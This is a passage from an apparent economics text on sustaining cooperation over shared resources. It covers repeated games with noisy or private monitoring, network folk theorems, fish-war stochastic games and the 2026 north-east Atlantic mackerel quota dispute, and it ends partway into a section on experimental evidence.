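Users may also be unable to tell whether a poor catch was caused by overfishing or bad weather. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel with the same problem. Each firm knows its own output and sees the market price, but the price depends on random demand as well as on total output. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all return to the one-round equilibrium for a set number of rounds, then resume the agreement.

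In equilibrium no firm cheats, so the firms know that every price war follows a fall in demand. They must still fight these wars, because if they ignored low prices whenever they were sure that no one had cheated, cheating would go unpunished and they could no longer be sure that the others were not cheating.

In the running example, suppose that each user either takes 30 units or cheats by taking 45, and that they see only a noisy reading of total use. An alarm goes off in 5% of rounds when both keep to the agreement, and in 50% of rounds when one cheats. After the first alarm, both take 40 for ever. The average payoff V of a user who keeps to the agreement satisfies

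V = (1 − δ) × 1,800 + δ(0.95V + 0.05 × 1,600)

At δ = 0.9, V is about 1,738. False alarms therefore lower each user's payoff by an average of 62 a round, compared with perfect monitoring. The agreement has a 36% chance of lasting 20 rounds, and it is certain to collapse eventually.

Cheating gains 225 and raises the chance of an alarm by 45 percentage points. An alarm ends an agreement that was worth an extra 200 a round for as long as it lasted. The deterrence condition is

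225 ≤ 0.45 × 200δ/(1 − 0.95δ)

At δ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 559, so restraint holds. At δ = 0.6 it is only 126 and restraint fails, although 0.6 is above the perfect-monitoring threshold of 0.53. Noise at these error rates raises the threshold to 0.74 because cheating goes undetected half the time and because the agreement it puts at risk would not have lasted anyway.

Small amounts of overuse are harder to deter. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 9 units, and the alarm goes off when the reading is 15 units above the agreed total. This gives the same two error rates. But a user who takes 31 units instead of 30 raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6.2%. At δ = 0.9, that user gains 29 and loses about 15 in present value. With this trigger, the users can't sustain any cut if they are free to choose any amount. Lowering the trigger to 8 units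 above the agreed total would let them sustain cuts of up to 4.8 units each, but false alarms would occur in 19% of rounds, and each user would earn only about 1,654 on average.

### Cheaper punishments

If users only choose between keeping the agreement and taking 45 units, they don't need to abandon the agreement permanently after an alarm. At δ = 0.9, four rounds at 40 units are enough to deter cheating, while three are too few.

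They can also use Abreu's short punishment, but then they have to monitor the punishment too. Suppose both take 50 for one round after an alarm, and repeat this if the reading suggests that someone took too little. If the error rates are again 5% and 50%, the plan works whenever δ is at least 0.63.

| After an alarm | Threshold | Average payoff at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both take 40 for ever | 0.74 | 1,738 |
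| Both take 40 for four rounds | 0.87 | 1,773 |
| Both take 50 for one round | 0.63 | 1,764 |

None of these plans reaches 1,800, and no plan with a shared punishment can. If cheating gains a user 225 and makes punishment 45 percentage points more likely, the punishment must reduce each user's payoffs by at least 500 in present value to deter it. Punishment starts in 5% of rounds even if nobody cheats, which reduces each user's average payoff by at least 25 a round, so that average can't exceed 1,775, however patient the users are.

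Users can change the trigger. With the same bell curve, a higher trigger would produce false alarms in 1% of rounds and detect a cheat 25% of the time. The punishment would then have to impose a loss of about 940, but it would start so rarely that the average loss would fall from 25 to about 9. Heavier punishments do require more patience, and under permanent reversion to 40, the threshold would rise from 0.74 to 0.83.

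In 1986, Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti worked out the best plans of this kind for a cartel. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) reproduces Pearce's later explanation. A wide range of triggers with a mild punishment usually wastes more than a narrow range with a severe one, because it distinguishes good behaviour from bad less reliably. The cartel should therefore use the most severe punishment available. After each round of the best equilibrium, the firms either start that equilibrium again or begin the worst one. They only ever play the first round of one or the other, so they produce just two quantities. The plan with 30 and 50 units has this form, though 50 may not be the best second quantity.

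### Signals that identify the offender

Shared punishments are wasteful because a false alarm harms everyone. If a signal points to one user, the group can instead move part of that user's share to the others.

Suppose each of the two users has its own intake gauge, which both can read, with error rates of 5% and 50%. An alarm on one gauge must again cost that user 500 in present value. When total use is 60, each unit is worth 60. At δ = 0.99, the users can impose the loss by moving just 0.084 units from that user to the other in every later round. Total use stays at 60, so the other user gains what the first loses. Both users have false alarms equally often, so neither loses on average.

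A long run of bad luck could still leave one user with such a small share that cheating becomes more tempting. The plan must therefore stop the shares from drifting too far, which wastes some of the payoff. In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem showing that this waste is negligible for very patient players. Sugaya and Wolitzky explain in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (2023) that the changes in future payoffs that deter cheating shrink in proportion to 1 − δ. Players can then make these changes almost entirely by transferring payoffs among themselves, and the waste disappears as δ approaches 1.

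The theorem requires signals that distinguish one player's departures from another's. The usual condition, *pairwise full rank*, means roughly that no change in one player's behaviour shifts the probabilities of the signals in the same way as a change in another's. If each of two players has two actions, the condition requires at least three possible signals. The two gauges produce four, but a single alarm on total use produces only two.

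In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) show how much firms can lose when they observe a signal with only two values. Two firms see only whether the market price is high or low. The price is high 90% of the time if both restrict output, 80% if one does and 10% if neither does. If one firm cheats, a low price becomes only 10 percentage points more likely, so the punishment must cost each firm ten times what it could gain by cheating. But the price is low in 10% of rounds even when both restrict output, so false alarms cost each firm as much per round as it could gain by cheating once, however patient the firms are.

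A two-valued signal is less limiting when users do best by taking turns. *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring* (2013) includes a prisoner's dilemma in which alternating gives both players more than cooperating at the same time. Only the player whose turn it is to hold back has a reason to cheat, because the other is already doing what is best for itself in that round. The players therefore know whom to suspect after a bad signal.

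Good signals make restraint possible, but users still have to coordinate on it. Matsushima (2023), in *Preventing Global Catastrophes*, points to climate negotiations, where countries gradually became able to monitor each other's emission cuts largely, though imperfectly, but did not begin to sanction free riders on their own.

### Frequent readings

Shorter rounds make restraint easier under perfect monitoring, but with noisy readings they can have the opposite effect.

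Suppose the two users read a single gauge of total use every month instead of once a year. A month of overuse shifts the reading by a twelfth as much as a year of overuse, but random errors partly cancel over a year, so the typical monthly error is more than a quarter of the yearly one. If the users still accept a 5% rate of false alarms per reading, they will detect a cheat 12% of the time instead of 50%. The best average payoff under a shared punishment falls from 1,775 to about 1,642 a year. With weekly readings, the detection rate is 8%, and the losses from false alarms would exceed the 200 that restraint is worth.

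Triggering punishment less often would waste less, but the punishment would have to be heavier, and there is a limit to how much users can lose. They might do better to see readings less often. If they could change their use every month but saw only one reading at the end of the year, the best payoff with the same 5% trigger would be about 1,741, ignoring discounting within the year.

Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved in 2007 that this problem can make collusion impossible. In their model, two firms sell the same product, and noisy information about the price arrives continuously, without sudden jumps. As the time between decisions shrinks, the firms lose the ability to collude, even if they can pay each other or punish one firm more than the other. The price depends only on total output, so the firms can't tell from it which one to punish.

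Sugaya and Wolitzky describe more generally how good monitoring must be for a given level of patience. They measure the *detectability* of a form of cheating by how much it changes the probability of each signal. The change is squared and divided by the signal's probability without cheating, and the results are added up. For the alarm with rates of 5% and 50%, this gives about 4.3. In any Nash equilibrium, averaging over the whole course of play,

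gain from cheating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff)

A player will resist a temptation only if its future payoff varies enough with the signals. The less informative the signals are, the more the payoff must vary. Because players discount later payoffs, the differences must also come fairly soon. The payoffs in individual rounds limit how large these differences can be.

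Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the bound to a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation is worth 1, mutual defection 0, defecting alone 2 and cooperating alone −1. Each player's action produces a separate public signal, which is correct with probability π. If π is 0.9 and δ is 0.9, the bound allows an average payoff of 0.997. If π falls to 0.55, the players can never cooperate at the same time in equilibrium. Raising δ to 0.99 then raises the limit on their average payoff to 0.95.

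The bound applies whether the signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator collects them all and advises each player what to do, so a group can't escape it by sharing information better. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. If detectability is large compared with 1 − δ, patient players can sustain almost any payoffs that are better for all of them than those of a one-round equilibrium. This result requires a separate public signal about each player, and no signal can be too rare.

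The same comparison explains why more frequent noisy readings don't bring the usual benefit of shorter rounds. Dividing each round in two roughly halves 1 − δ, but it also halves detectability, so the ratio stays about the same. Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved a folk theorem in 2010 for two players who act very often, but the players must also be very patient over calendar time.

Larger groups need more information in total to sustain cooperation. In *Repeated games with many players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky consider groups in which each player is monitored with independent noise. They measure monitoring by its channel capacity, the most information it can carry in a round. If this capacity divided by the number of players is much smaller than the discount rate, cooperation is impossible. If a fishery doubles its fleet without improving its records, its members may no longer be able to sustain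 restraint, even if they are as patient as before.

### Private readings

So far, users have seen the same signals. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben each have a gauge that only they can read, and that the errors in the two gauges are unrelated. Each plans to take 30 until their own gauge raises an alarm, and then to take 40 forever.

If Ann's alarm goes off in the first round, she has no reason to carry out the plan. She expects Ben to have kept the agreement, so she concludes that the alarm was false. She also learns nothing about his gauge, so as far as she knows, there is still a 95% chance that he will take 30 next, the same as without an alarm. If taking 30 is her best choice without an alarm, it is also her best choice after one. Ben can foresee that she won't punish him, so he has no reason to hold back.

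Cavounidis and colleagues trace this argument to Matsushima (1991). The argument rules out any plan in which players never randomize and always strictly prefer the action they take. Later research avoided this limit by making players indifferent between cooperating and punishing, so that they are willing to base the choice on their private signals. Ely and Välimäki built such equilibria in 2002, and Matsushima proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals in 2004. Generous tit-for-tat relies on the same kind of indifference.

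Another solution is for Ann and Ben to announce their readings to each other after every round, so that they can base their responses on a shared record. Each then needs a reason to report honestly, since Ann, for example, might falsely claim that there was an alarm to get a larger share.

### Users who see only their neighbours

Some users can observe their neighbours perfectly but no one else. A farmer on an irrigation canal, for example, may know what the next farm takes but nothing about farms further away. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies groups whose members can observe and talk to only their neighbours in a network. Patient members can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their minmax payoff, whatever the payoffs of the game, if and only if the network stays connected when any one member is removed. As in other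 folk theorems, the set of these outcomes must have full dimension.

Farms in a line fail the test because a farmer in the middle is the only link between the two ends and can withhold or distort any report between them. Cottages around a lake pass because news of an offence can travel both ways around the ring, so no single neighbour can stop it. Renault and Tomala had already shown that the condition is necessary. Benso proves that it is also sufficient, extending Laclau's result for four players.

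The strategy has four phases. Players follow the agreement until someone breaks it. The offender's neighbours then spread its name, the group punishes it, and afterwards everyone receives a reward for following the plan. The reward creates a temptation to accuse an innocent neighbour, so the communication phase has to expose false reports:

- Each message carries a freshly drawn random number. A neighbour who catches a lie repeats the number attached to it, which marks that message as false.
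- Players must send the same message to everyone in a chosen set of neighbours, so others can compare what they received.
- News takes time to travel through the network. A player who reports a distant offence too early could not have known about it and must be lying.

Reliable reporting is slow. If the longest loop in the network has k members, the communication phase lasts (k − 3)(2k − 3) rounds, which is 5 rounds in a ring of four and 119 in a ring of ten. Under grim trigger, ten users need a δ of 0.75 if they can respond at once. If they had to wait 120 rounds while an offender kept overusing, they would need about 0.998. The theorem guarantees only that some δ below 1 is high enough, so a group with annual rounds could meet the theorem's condition and still be unable to use the strategy.

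The proof also assumes that sending a message does not itself lower a player's payoff, and that players never believe two members have departed from the plan at the same time. It would therefore not cover two neighbours who agree to hide each other's overuse.

### When nobody knows the exact discount factor

Several of these solutions require players to be exactly indifferent, which means they must know δ precisely. Cavounidis and colleagues ask which equilibria hold without that knowledge. A *Blackwell equilibrium* is a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium at every discount factor above some level. It is named after the mathematician David Blackwell, who introduced a similar requirement for individual decisions in 1962.

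Under grim trigger, users who see each other's actions can follow the same plan at any δ above 9/17. The noisy version, with 5% false alarms, also works without changes at any δ above 0.74. Generous tit-for-tat has no such range, because its rate of forgiveness must match δ exactly.

The effect of the stricter requirement depends on what players can observe:

| What players see | What survives |
|---|---|
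| Every action | A folk theorem, sometimes with a higher floor on payoffs |
| The same noisy signal | Almost always only plans without randomization, apart from one-round equilibria |
| Separate, unrelated private signals | Only the one-round equilibrium, in games like the prisoner's dilemma |

When players see every action, randomization matters only for some punishments. A punisher who randomizes must be equally willing to take each action at every high δ. As in the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, the actions' payoffs must then match in every round, so later rewards cannot make up for a worse payoff in the current round. This rules out some harsh punishments and, in one of their examples, raises the lowest payoff the others can impose on a player from 0.5 to 0.75.

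With a noisy public signal, players are usually unwilling to randomize between two actions even if both give the same payoff in the current round. The actions make different signals more likely, and the signals affect what everyone does next, so the later payoffs will almost never match as well. In the example with high and low prices, firms that know δ exactly could raise their best equal payoff by about 4% by sometimes cheating at random. Randomizing makes the price more informative about cheating because a low price is much more likely when both firms cheat. The gain disappears if the firms don't know δ exactly. A folk theorem still holds if the signals can identify offenders without any randomization, although it covers a smaller set of payoffs.

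Restraint is hardest to sustain when signals are private. If the signals are unrelated, players will respond to them only when indifferent between actions. In a prisoner's dilemma no player is ever indifferent within a single round, so players defect in every round. Cavounidis and colleagues acknowledge that completely unrelated signals are a special case.

This result does not hold for every game. In their hawk-dove example, two players who share get 4 each, one who is aggressive towards a sharer gets 5 and leaves the other 1, and two aggressive players get nothing. If one player is aggressive half the time, sharing and aggression earn the other the same on average in that round. The players can therefore share in odd rounds and base their choices in even rounds on their private readings. A player who is aggressive in an odd round raises the chance of facing aggression in the next from 50%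 to 94%. This deters aggression at every δ above 18/23, or about 0.78. The resource game with a choice of 30 or 40 units has no such tie, because taking 40 always earns more in a single round. If its users have unrelated private readings and cannot communicate, they can sustain restraint only by tailoring their strategies to a discount factor they know exactly.

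## Resources that can be depleted

The resource in the running example recovers fully before every round. A fish stock or an aquifer often does not, so overuse this year leaves everyone with less next year. Users who retaliate by taking more therefore harm their own future as well as the offender's. Game theorists call this kind of situation a *stochastic game*, in which the payoffs in each round depend on a *state*, such as the size of the stock, and the players' actions help determine the next state.

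### The fish war

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, studied two countries that fish the same stock. Neither affects the price of the other's fish or the cost of catching them. They harm each other only by leaving fewer fish for later seasons. If a share y of the unfished stock remains after fishing, the next season starts with a share of

y^α

where α is between 0 and 1. Each country's payoff for a season is the logarithm of its catch, so a 10% larger catch is worth as much to a country that catches little as to one that catches a lot.

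Suppose the unfished stock is 1,000 tonnes, α is 0.5 and δ is 0.8. If fishing leaves 160 tonnes, the remaining share of the unfished stock is 0.16. Its square root is 0.4, so the next season starts with 400 tonnes.

If a country leaves 1% more fish in the water, the stock is 0.5% larger next season, 0.25% larger the season after, and so on. With discounting, these gains are worth 0.4% + 0.16% + 0.064% + …, or about 0.67% of a season's catch. Weighing this against the catch it gives up now, a country does best to take 60% of whatever its partner leaves.

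A single owner would take 60% of the stock and leave 40%. Two countries that wanted the best joint result would take 30% each, which also leaves 40%. But if each takes 60% of what the other leaves, each gets 37.5% and only 25% remains. In general, the share left in the water is αδ at the joint optimum and αδ/(2 − αδ) in equilibrium.

| | Joint optimum | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's share of the stock | 30% | 37.5% |
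| Share left in the water | 40% | 25% |
| Long-run stock (tonnes) | 400 | 250 |
| Long-run catch of each country (tonnes) | 120 | 94 |

With five countries, only 12% of the fish stay in the water each season, the stock settles at 118 tonnes, and the five together catch 104 tonnes a season instead of 240.

Restraint raises the two countries' long-run catch by 28%, but each must first cut its catch from 94 to 75 tonnes while the stock rebuilds from 250 tonnes. Allowing for this delay, restraint is worth as much to them as a 9% larger catch every season.

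This equilibrium involves no retaliation. In Levhari and Mirman's model, each country responds to the size of the stock, not to the other's past actions. A country that finds fewer fish takes the same share of them whether its partner overfished or the water was too warm.

### Retaliation through the stock

In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) added history-dependent strategies to the same model and worked out when they can sustain the jointly best catches. In the simplest of these strategies, grim trigger, both countries take 30% of the stock until one takes more, and then both take 37.5% for ever.

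At a stock of 400 tonnes, the most profitable breach is to take 168 tonnes instead of 120. This raises the offender's payoff by 0.34 in the first season but leaves 112 tonnes in the water instead of 160. The smaller stock reduces the offender's payoff in later seasons by 0.24 even if its partner never responds, so the net gain before retaliation is only 0.10. Retaliation reduces the payoff by a further 0.36, which is enough to deter the breach. With α at 0.5, grim trigger works whenever δ is at least about 0.55.

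Lasting damage helps deterrence because the offender bears part of it, but it also makes retaliation slow. The table tracks the offender after a breach under grim trigger and under a form of penance. In this form, the offender may take only 20% of the stock for one season while its partner takes 40%, and then both return to 30%.

| Season | Stock, grim trigger | Offender's catch | Stock, penance | Offender's catch |
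|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (breach) | 400 | 168 | 400 | 168 |
| 2 | 335 | 125 | 335 | 67 |
| 3 | 289 | 108 | 366 | 110 |
| 4 | 269 | 101 | 383 | 115 |
| Long run | 250 | 94 | 400 | 120 |

In the first season of retaliation under grim trigger, the offender catches more than the 120 tonnes it was allowed before the breach. It loses only later, as the stock shrinks, and its innocent partner then loses just as much. Under penance, only the offender loses, and it does so immediately. The two countries still take 60% of the stock between them, so the stock recovers during the punishment. The plan is subgame-perfect at δ = 0.8. An offender loses 0.32 through the penance, but could gain only 0.10 by breaking the agreement and 0.25 by refusing the penance.

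*Cooperation on Climate-Change Mitigation* (Mason, Polasky and Tarui, 2016) applies the same idea to greenhouse gases, where the stock is the amount already in the air. After a breach, the offender has to emit very little for one period, while the others emit just enough more to bring total emissions to the best level for the new stock. With this design and some mild assumptions, the only condition to check is whether the offender would accept its punishment.

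In the simulations, the scheme failed when countries had low discount factors (were impatient), as expected, but it could also fail when they were very patient. One reason may be that patient countries want deeper cuts, which increase the temptation to cheat.

For a renewable resource, *Cooperation in the commons* (2006) relies instead on the worst credible punishment available. Tarui and colleagues later extended this approach to harvests that other users cannot see. Even the worst punishment cannot leave a user worse off than quitting the commons would. As Mason and colleagues point out, a user of a commons can always leave and earn its living elsewhere, whereas no country can leave the climate.

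### A stock that is already low

In the fish war, the patience threshold is the same at every stock level, because catches, temptations and losses all shrink in proportion to the stock. Few real resources behave this way. When a stock is badly depleted, users may have to stop fishing for years before they benefit from restraint.

Suppose overfishing has damaged the resource in the running example, so that each unit is worth 60 minus total use instead of 120 minus total use. If both fleets keep fishing independently, they take 20 units each and earn 400 each a round. If both stop for T rounds, the resource recovers, and each can then earn 1,800 a round under the old agreement. A fleet that fishes alone during the closure earns 900 that round, but the closure then collapses and both go back to earning 400.

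At δ = 0.8, a fleet that breaks the closure gets an average of 500 a round. Keeping to a closure of T rounds gives 1,800 × 0.8ᵀ, which is 590 for five rounds and 472 for six, so the fleets can sustain five rounds but not six. A six-round closure would still be worthwhile, since the fleets can get at most 450 each from the damaged stock. At δ = 0.9, they could sustain a closure of up to 13 rounds.

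The same pattern appears in more general models of a growing asset with several owners. There can be a critical stock level above which trigger strategies sustain efficient use and below which they do not. Owners who start only a little below that level can still reach it, though later than would be efficient, by taking enough that nobody has to wait too long for a return but little enough that the stock grows. Once the stock reaches the critical level, they switch to the efficient plan and enforce it with trigger strategies.

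A worse state can also make cooperation easier. Mason and colleagues found cases in which countries could not sustain their climate treaty at low concentrations of greenhouse gas but could at high ones. In their model, each extra tonne does more harm when concentrations are already high, so a breakdown of the treaty does more harm as the problem gets worse. Whether depletion strengthens a threat depends on how much harm further damage would do and how soon. Depletion weakens the threat when most of the damage has already happened and repair is slow.

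### Irreversible collapse

Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved that very patient players can sustain the usual wide range of outcomes when the state changes over time. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) lists the theorem's conditions. The long-run payoffs that the players can reach and their long-run minmax payoffs must not depend on the starting state, and the set of reachable payoffs must have full dimension, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem.

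The first condition is reasonable for a resource that can always recover. In the fish war, even a stock of 1 tonne grows back to 364 tonnes in six seasons if the countries leave 40% of the fish each season. Six bad seasons hardly matter to a user with a δ close to 1, so that user can earn nearly the same in the long run from any starting stock.

Extinction breaks the condition because it is an *absorbing state*, one that the game can enter but never leave. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) avoids the problem by requiring that no single player can stop the game from moving between any two states. The paper also shows that any one-round game can be made the first round of a stochastic game if the players then move to a state where nothing they do matters, so that the game formally continues forever but nobody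 can retaliate.

A risk of collapse also limits how much patience can help sustain restraint. If the users cannot prevent the collapse, the risk lowers their effective discount factor, just as a risk that the relationship will end would. However patient they are, that factor cannot exceed the resource's chance of surviving each round.

In *Catastrophe and Cooperation*, Heijnen and Dam (2018) studied countries that can make a climate catastrophe less likely but cannot rule it out. If the catastrophe happens, each country permanently loses a different share of its income. After that, no country has any reason to cut emissions, so countries have no means of punishing one another. In general, the countries cannot sustain the best outcome, even if they are very patient. They can often achieve the same total cut in emissions as in the best outcome, but countries with little to lose will join only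 if their own cuts are small, so the most exposed countries make most of the cuts.

Heijnen and Dam also find that more patience can reduce the cuts in a stable agreement. They explain that cuts only postpone the catastrophe, and a very patient country cares mostly about the endless years after it. This explanation seems incomplete, because the costs of cutting also fall before the catastrophe and so matter less to such a country too. The limit on the effective discount factor is a stronger reason to doubt that patience will be enough.

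Kirk (2025) is more hopeful in *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*. One party, the exploiter, decides how much to extract from a relationship. The other cannot leave but can vary its effort. If extraction pushes the state out of a safe region, the relationship fails for good. In a *sustainable exploitation equilibrium*, the state never leaves the safe region, no safe alternative would help one party without hurting the other, and the exploiter gets as much as possible within those limits.

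Kirk proves that any equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the current state avoids collapse if three conditions hold: the exploiter always has a safe option, every unsafe action carries at least some minimum risk, and the loss from failure is large enough. The exploiter may still push the relationship to the edge of the safe region.

The result depends heavily on failure being "costly enough". Suppose an exploiter can earn 100 a year safely, or 150 a year with a 10% yearly risk of losing everything. The safe option is worth 100/(1 − δ), and the risky one is worth 150/(1 − 0.9δ). An exploiter with a δ below 0.83 takes the risk. Kirk's theorem excludes this case by adding a penalty for failure that is as large as necessary. In a fishery, the penalty is the lost income, which may not be large enough.

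When users share a resource, none of them has a safe option if the others can destroy the stock on their own. Suppose two users face the choice between 100 and 150, and each one who takes the risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse. Here, retaliating against a reckless partner means becoming reckless too.

| Discount factor | What the two users can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | Safe use fails even with this threat |
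| 0.75 to 0.83 | Safe use, but only under the threat of recklessness |
| 0.83 to 0.91 | Safe use without any threat, or joint recklessness |
| Above 0.91 | Only safe use, since each prefers it whatever the other does |

The threat therefore helps only in a narrow range of δ. Users with a δ above 0.91 would never carry it out, because they would not risk the stock to punish anyone. In this example they don't need the threat to show restraint. If the temptation to overuse were larger, they might be too patient for the threat to be credible, but not patient enough to show restraint without it. They would then need a punishment that doesn't use up the resource.

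### The dispute over north-east Atlantic mackerel

Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic swim through the waters of the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Greenland and the European Union. Russia fishes the same stock in international waters. Each autumn the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises on the total catch for the following year. The parties then have to divide it, and no court can make them accept a share.

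Norway, the EU, Iceland and the Faroe Islands were already negotiating over the mackerel stock in November 2013, according to The Nordic Page's *Norway and the EU agree to continue talks in the mackerel negotiations* (2013). Norway, the Faroe Islands and the UK reached a deal in June 2024, according to IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024). Iceland joined them in December 2025, after the others changed some of the 2024 shares "to bring Iceland on side", in the words of FiskerForum.

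In the four-party deal recorded in the UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), the parties set a total catch limit of 299,010 tonnes for 2026 and gave themselves 79.45% of it, nominally leaving the rest for everyone else. ICES had advised a total of at most 174,357 tonnes. Russia set its own quota of 67,548 tonnes, nearly five times its 2004 quota, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026).

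| Quotas for 2026 | Share of the four-party limit | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 30.55% | 91,348 |
| Norway | 26.40% | 78,939 |
| Faroe Islands | 12.00% | 35,881 |
| Iceland | 10.50% | 31,396 |
| Russia | 22.6% | 67,548 |
| These five together | 102% | 305,112 |
| ICES advice for all parties | 58% | 174,357 |

The four parties' quotas add up to 36% more than the advised catch for the whole ocean. Adding Russia's quota raises the excess to 75%, not counting any catch by the EU or Greenland.

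Actual catches may have been higher still. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reports that ICES advised a catch of just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027, 102% more than it advised for 2026. *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) describes the same advice as an 11% cut, probably because it compares the advice with the expected catch in 2026. If so, that catch would be about 395,000 tonnes, more than twice what ICES had advised.

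The parties' defence is that they cut the catch limit sharply. The new limit was 48% below the one for 2025, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*, and the Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025) presents the deal as a step towards one that includes all six. But the four parties said they acted at once because the stock was declining, and nothing in the deal suggests that fear of one another's retaliation played a part.

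The deal itself does little to deter a breach. A party may fish up to 10% over its quota, and any excess comes off its quota for the next year. This is a repayment rule with a factor of 1, below the 1/δ that linear compensation requires, so the excess works like an interest-free loan. The parties have agreed to apply the deal through 2028, and after that any of them can leave with a year's notice.

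The EU was left out, and a statement carried by EU Reporter objected that the four had signed without consulting it and had put the stock at risk. Europêche's *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field* makes the complaint more bluntly. Europêche speaks for the EU fishing industry and so has a stake, but its complaint has merit. The existing members adjusted their shares to win over a state that had stayed outside, instead of demanding penance, so any other state can see that it might gain by holding out.

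Europêche also says that the EU is following the ICES advice for 2026. If so, the EU did not respond to the others' quotas by overfishing. Such restraint makes sense for a party that expects to fish the same stock for decades, because overfishing would hurt its own fleet too. It would also mean that the four faced no immediate loss of fish for leaving the EU out.

The parties' quotas add up to more than both the advice and their own limit. If retaliation were holding the parties back, the total would probably be near the advice, or at least within the limit, so the quotas look much more like escalation than deterrence. The threat of a depleted stock may have kept the parties from going further, but quotas alone can't show what would have happened without it.

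The response to Russia looks more like a deliberate punishment. In 2026 the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, capped Russia's mackerel catch there at 1,495 tonnes, about 2% of the quota Russia had set itself. Other members may not refuel Russian vessels that carry more than this or accept fish from them at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland also apply the restrictions in their own waters and have closed their ports to such vessels, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026).

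These measures make overfishing more expensive without using up any fish, so the countries that impose them don't damage their own future catches. They took effect on 28 August 2026, too recently to show much about whether they work. Russia's quota for 2027 will be better evidence, but the larger stock will make it harder to interpret. ICES now puts the spawning stock above its precautionary limit, and its advice for 2027 is higher than the limit that the four parties set for 2026. Strong (2026) reported in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* that British fishermen and processors welcomed the increase and called for a wider agreement. With twice as much fish to share, the parties could come closer to the advice even if the measures deterred no one.

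## Evidence from experiments and oil quotas

Nobody knows how heavily Norway or Russia discounts future mackerel catches, or how much either would have caught if it had not feared retaliation. In laboratory experiments, researchers can set the payoffs and the chance of another round, then compare groups that differ in only one respect. The results support the theory's main prediction about patience. But people often fail to cooperate when they could, and when mistakes are possible, they retaliate more slowly than tit-for-tat or grim trigger requires.

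### The chance of another round

Experimenters create a game without a known last round by announcing a fixed probability that play will continue after each round. This probability serves as δ. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978. Their subjects played only one repeated prisoner's dilemma at each probability, against a computer program. Cooperation rose modestly with the probability of continuing.

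Later experiments let people play many repeated games in a row and found a much larger effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities. They used the data to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have found with more experienced players. Roth and Murnighan's payoffs are the same as the helping game's except in scale, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 1/3.

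| Share cooperating in the first round | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's subjects | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate for a player's 1st repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate for the 7th | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate for the 15th | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Among beginners, cooperation rates differ by about 14 percentage points between the lowest and highest δ. By the 15th game the difference is 61 points, because players learn to defect when the game will probably end soon and to cooperate when it probably won't. Fewer studies ran for 15 games, so the last row is less certain. Dal Bó and Fréchette helped write the papers that supplied 73% of the subjects, but they report that their main results hold in other researchers' data.

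In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games with a random end to games of the same expected length with a known end. Players cooperated significantly more when the end was random. The difference is less clear in contribution games. According to the survey, Lugovskyy and colleagues found that a random end did not raise contributions overall, although contributions fell further by the last round when players knew which round would be the last.

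Cooperation does not collapse as completely as the backward-induction argument predicts when players know which round is the last. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) summarises experiments in which people played many ten-round games. Even after practice, most players cooperated early in each game. Cooperation began to decline around the fifth round and was rare after the eighth.

Friedman and Oprea tested how much the speed of response matters. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time. In one treatment, both players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and each saw the other's moves at once. In a second, the minute was divided into eight rounds, and in a third it was a single round. Once behaviour had settled, pairs spent nearly 80% of the time in mutual cooperation when they could switch freely, about 30% with eight rounds and almost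 none with one. In a follow-up that varied the number of rounds from two to 60, cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the rounds became shorter.

All these pairs knew when the minute would end, so strict backward reasoning predicts no cooperation at any speed. But with one-second rounds, a player who waits for the other to defect first loses only about a second's worth of payoff. Friedman and Oprea explain their results by supposing that players ignore losses this small, much like the players in Chou and Geanakoplos's theorem. Players in the experiment saw every move without error, so the result may not hold when readings are noisy.

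### Defection above the threshold

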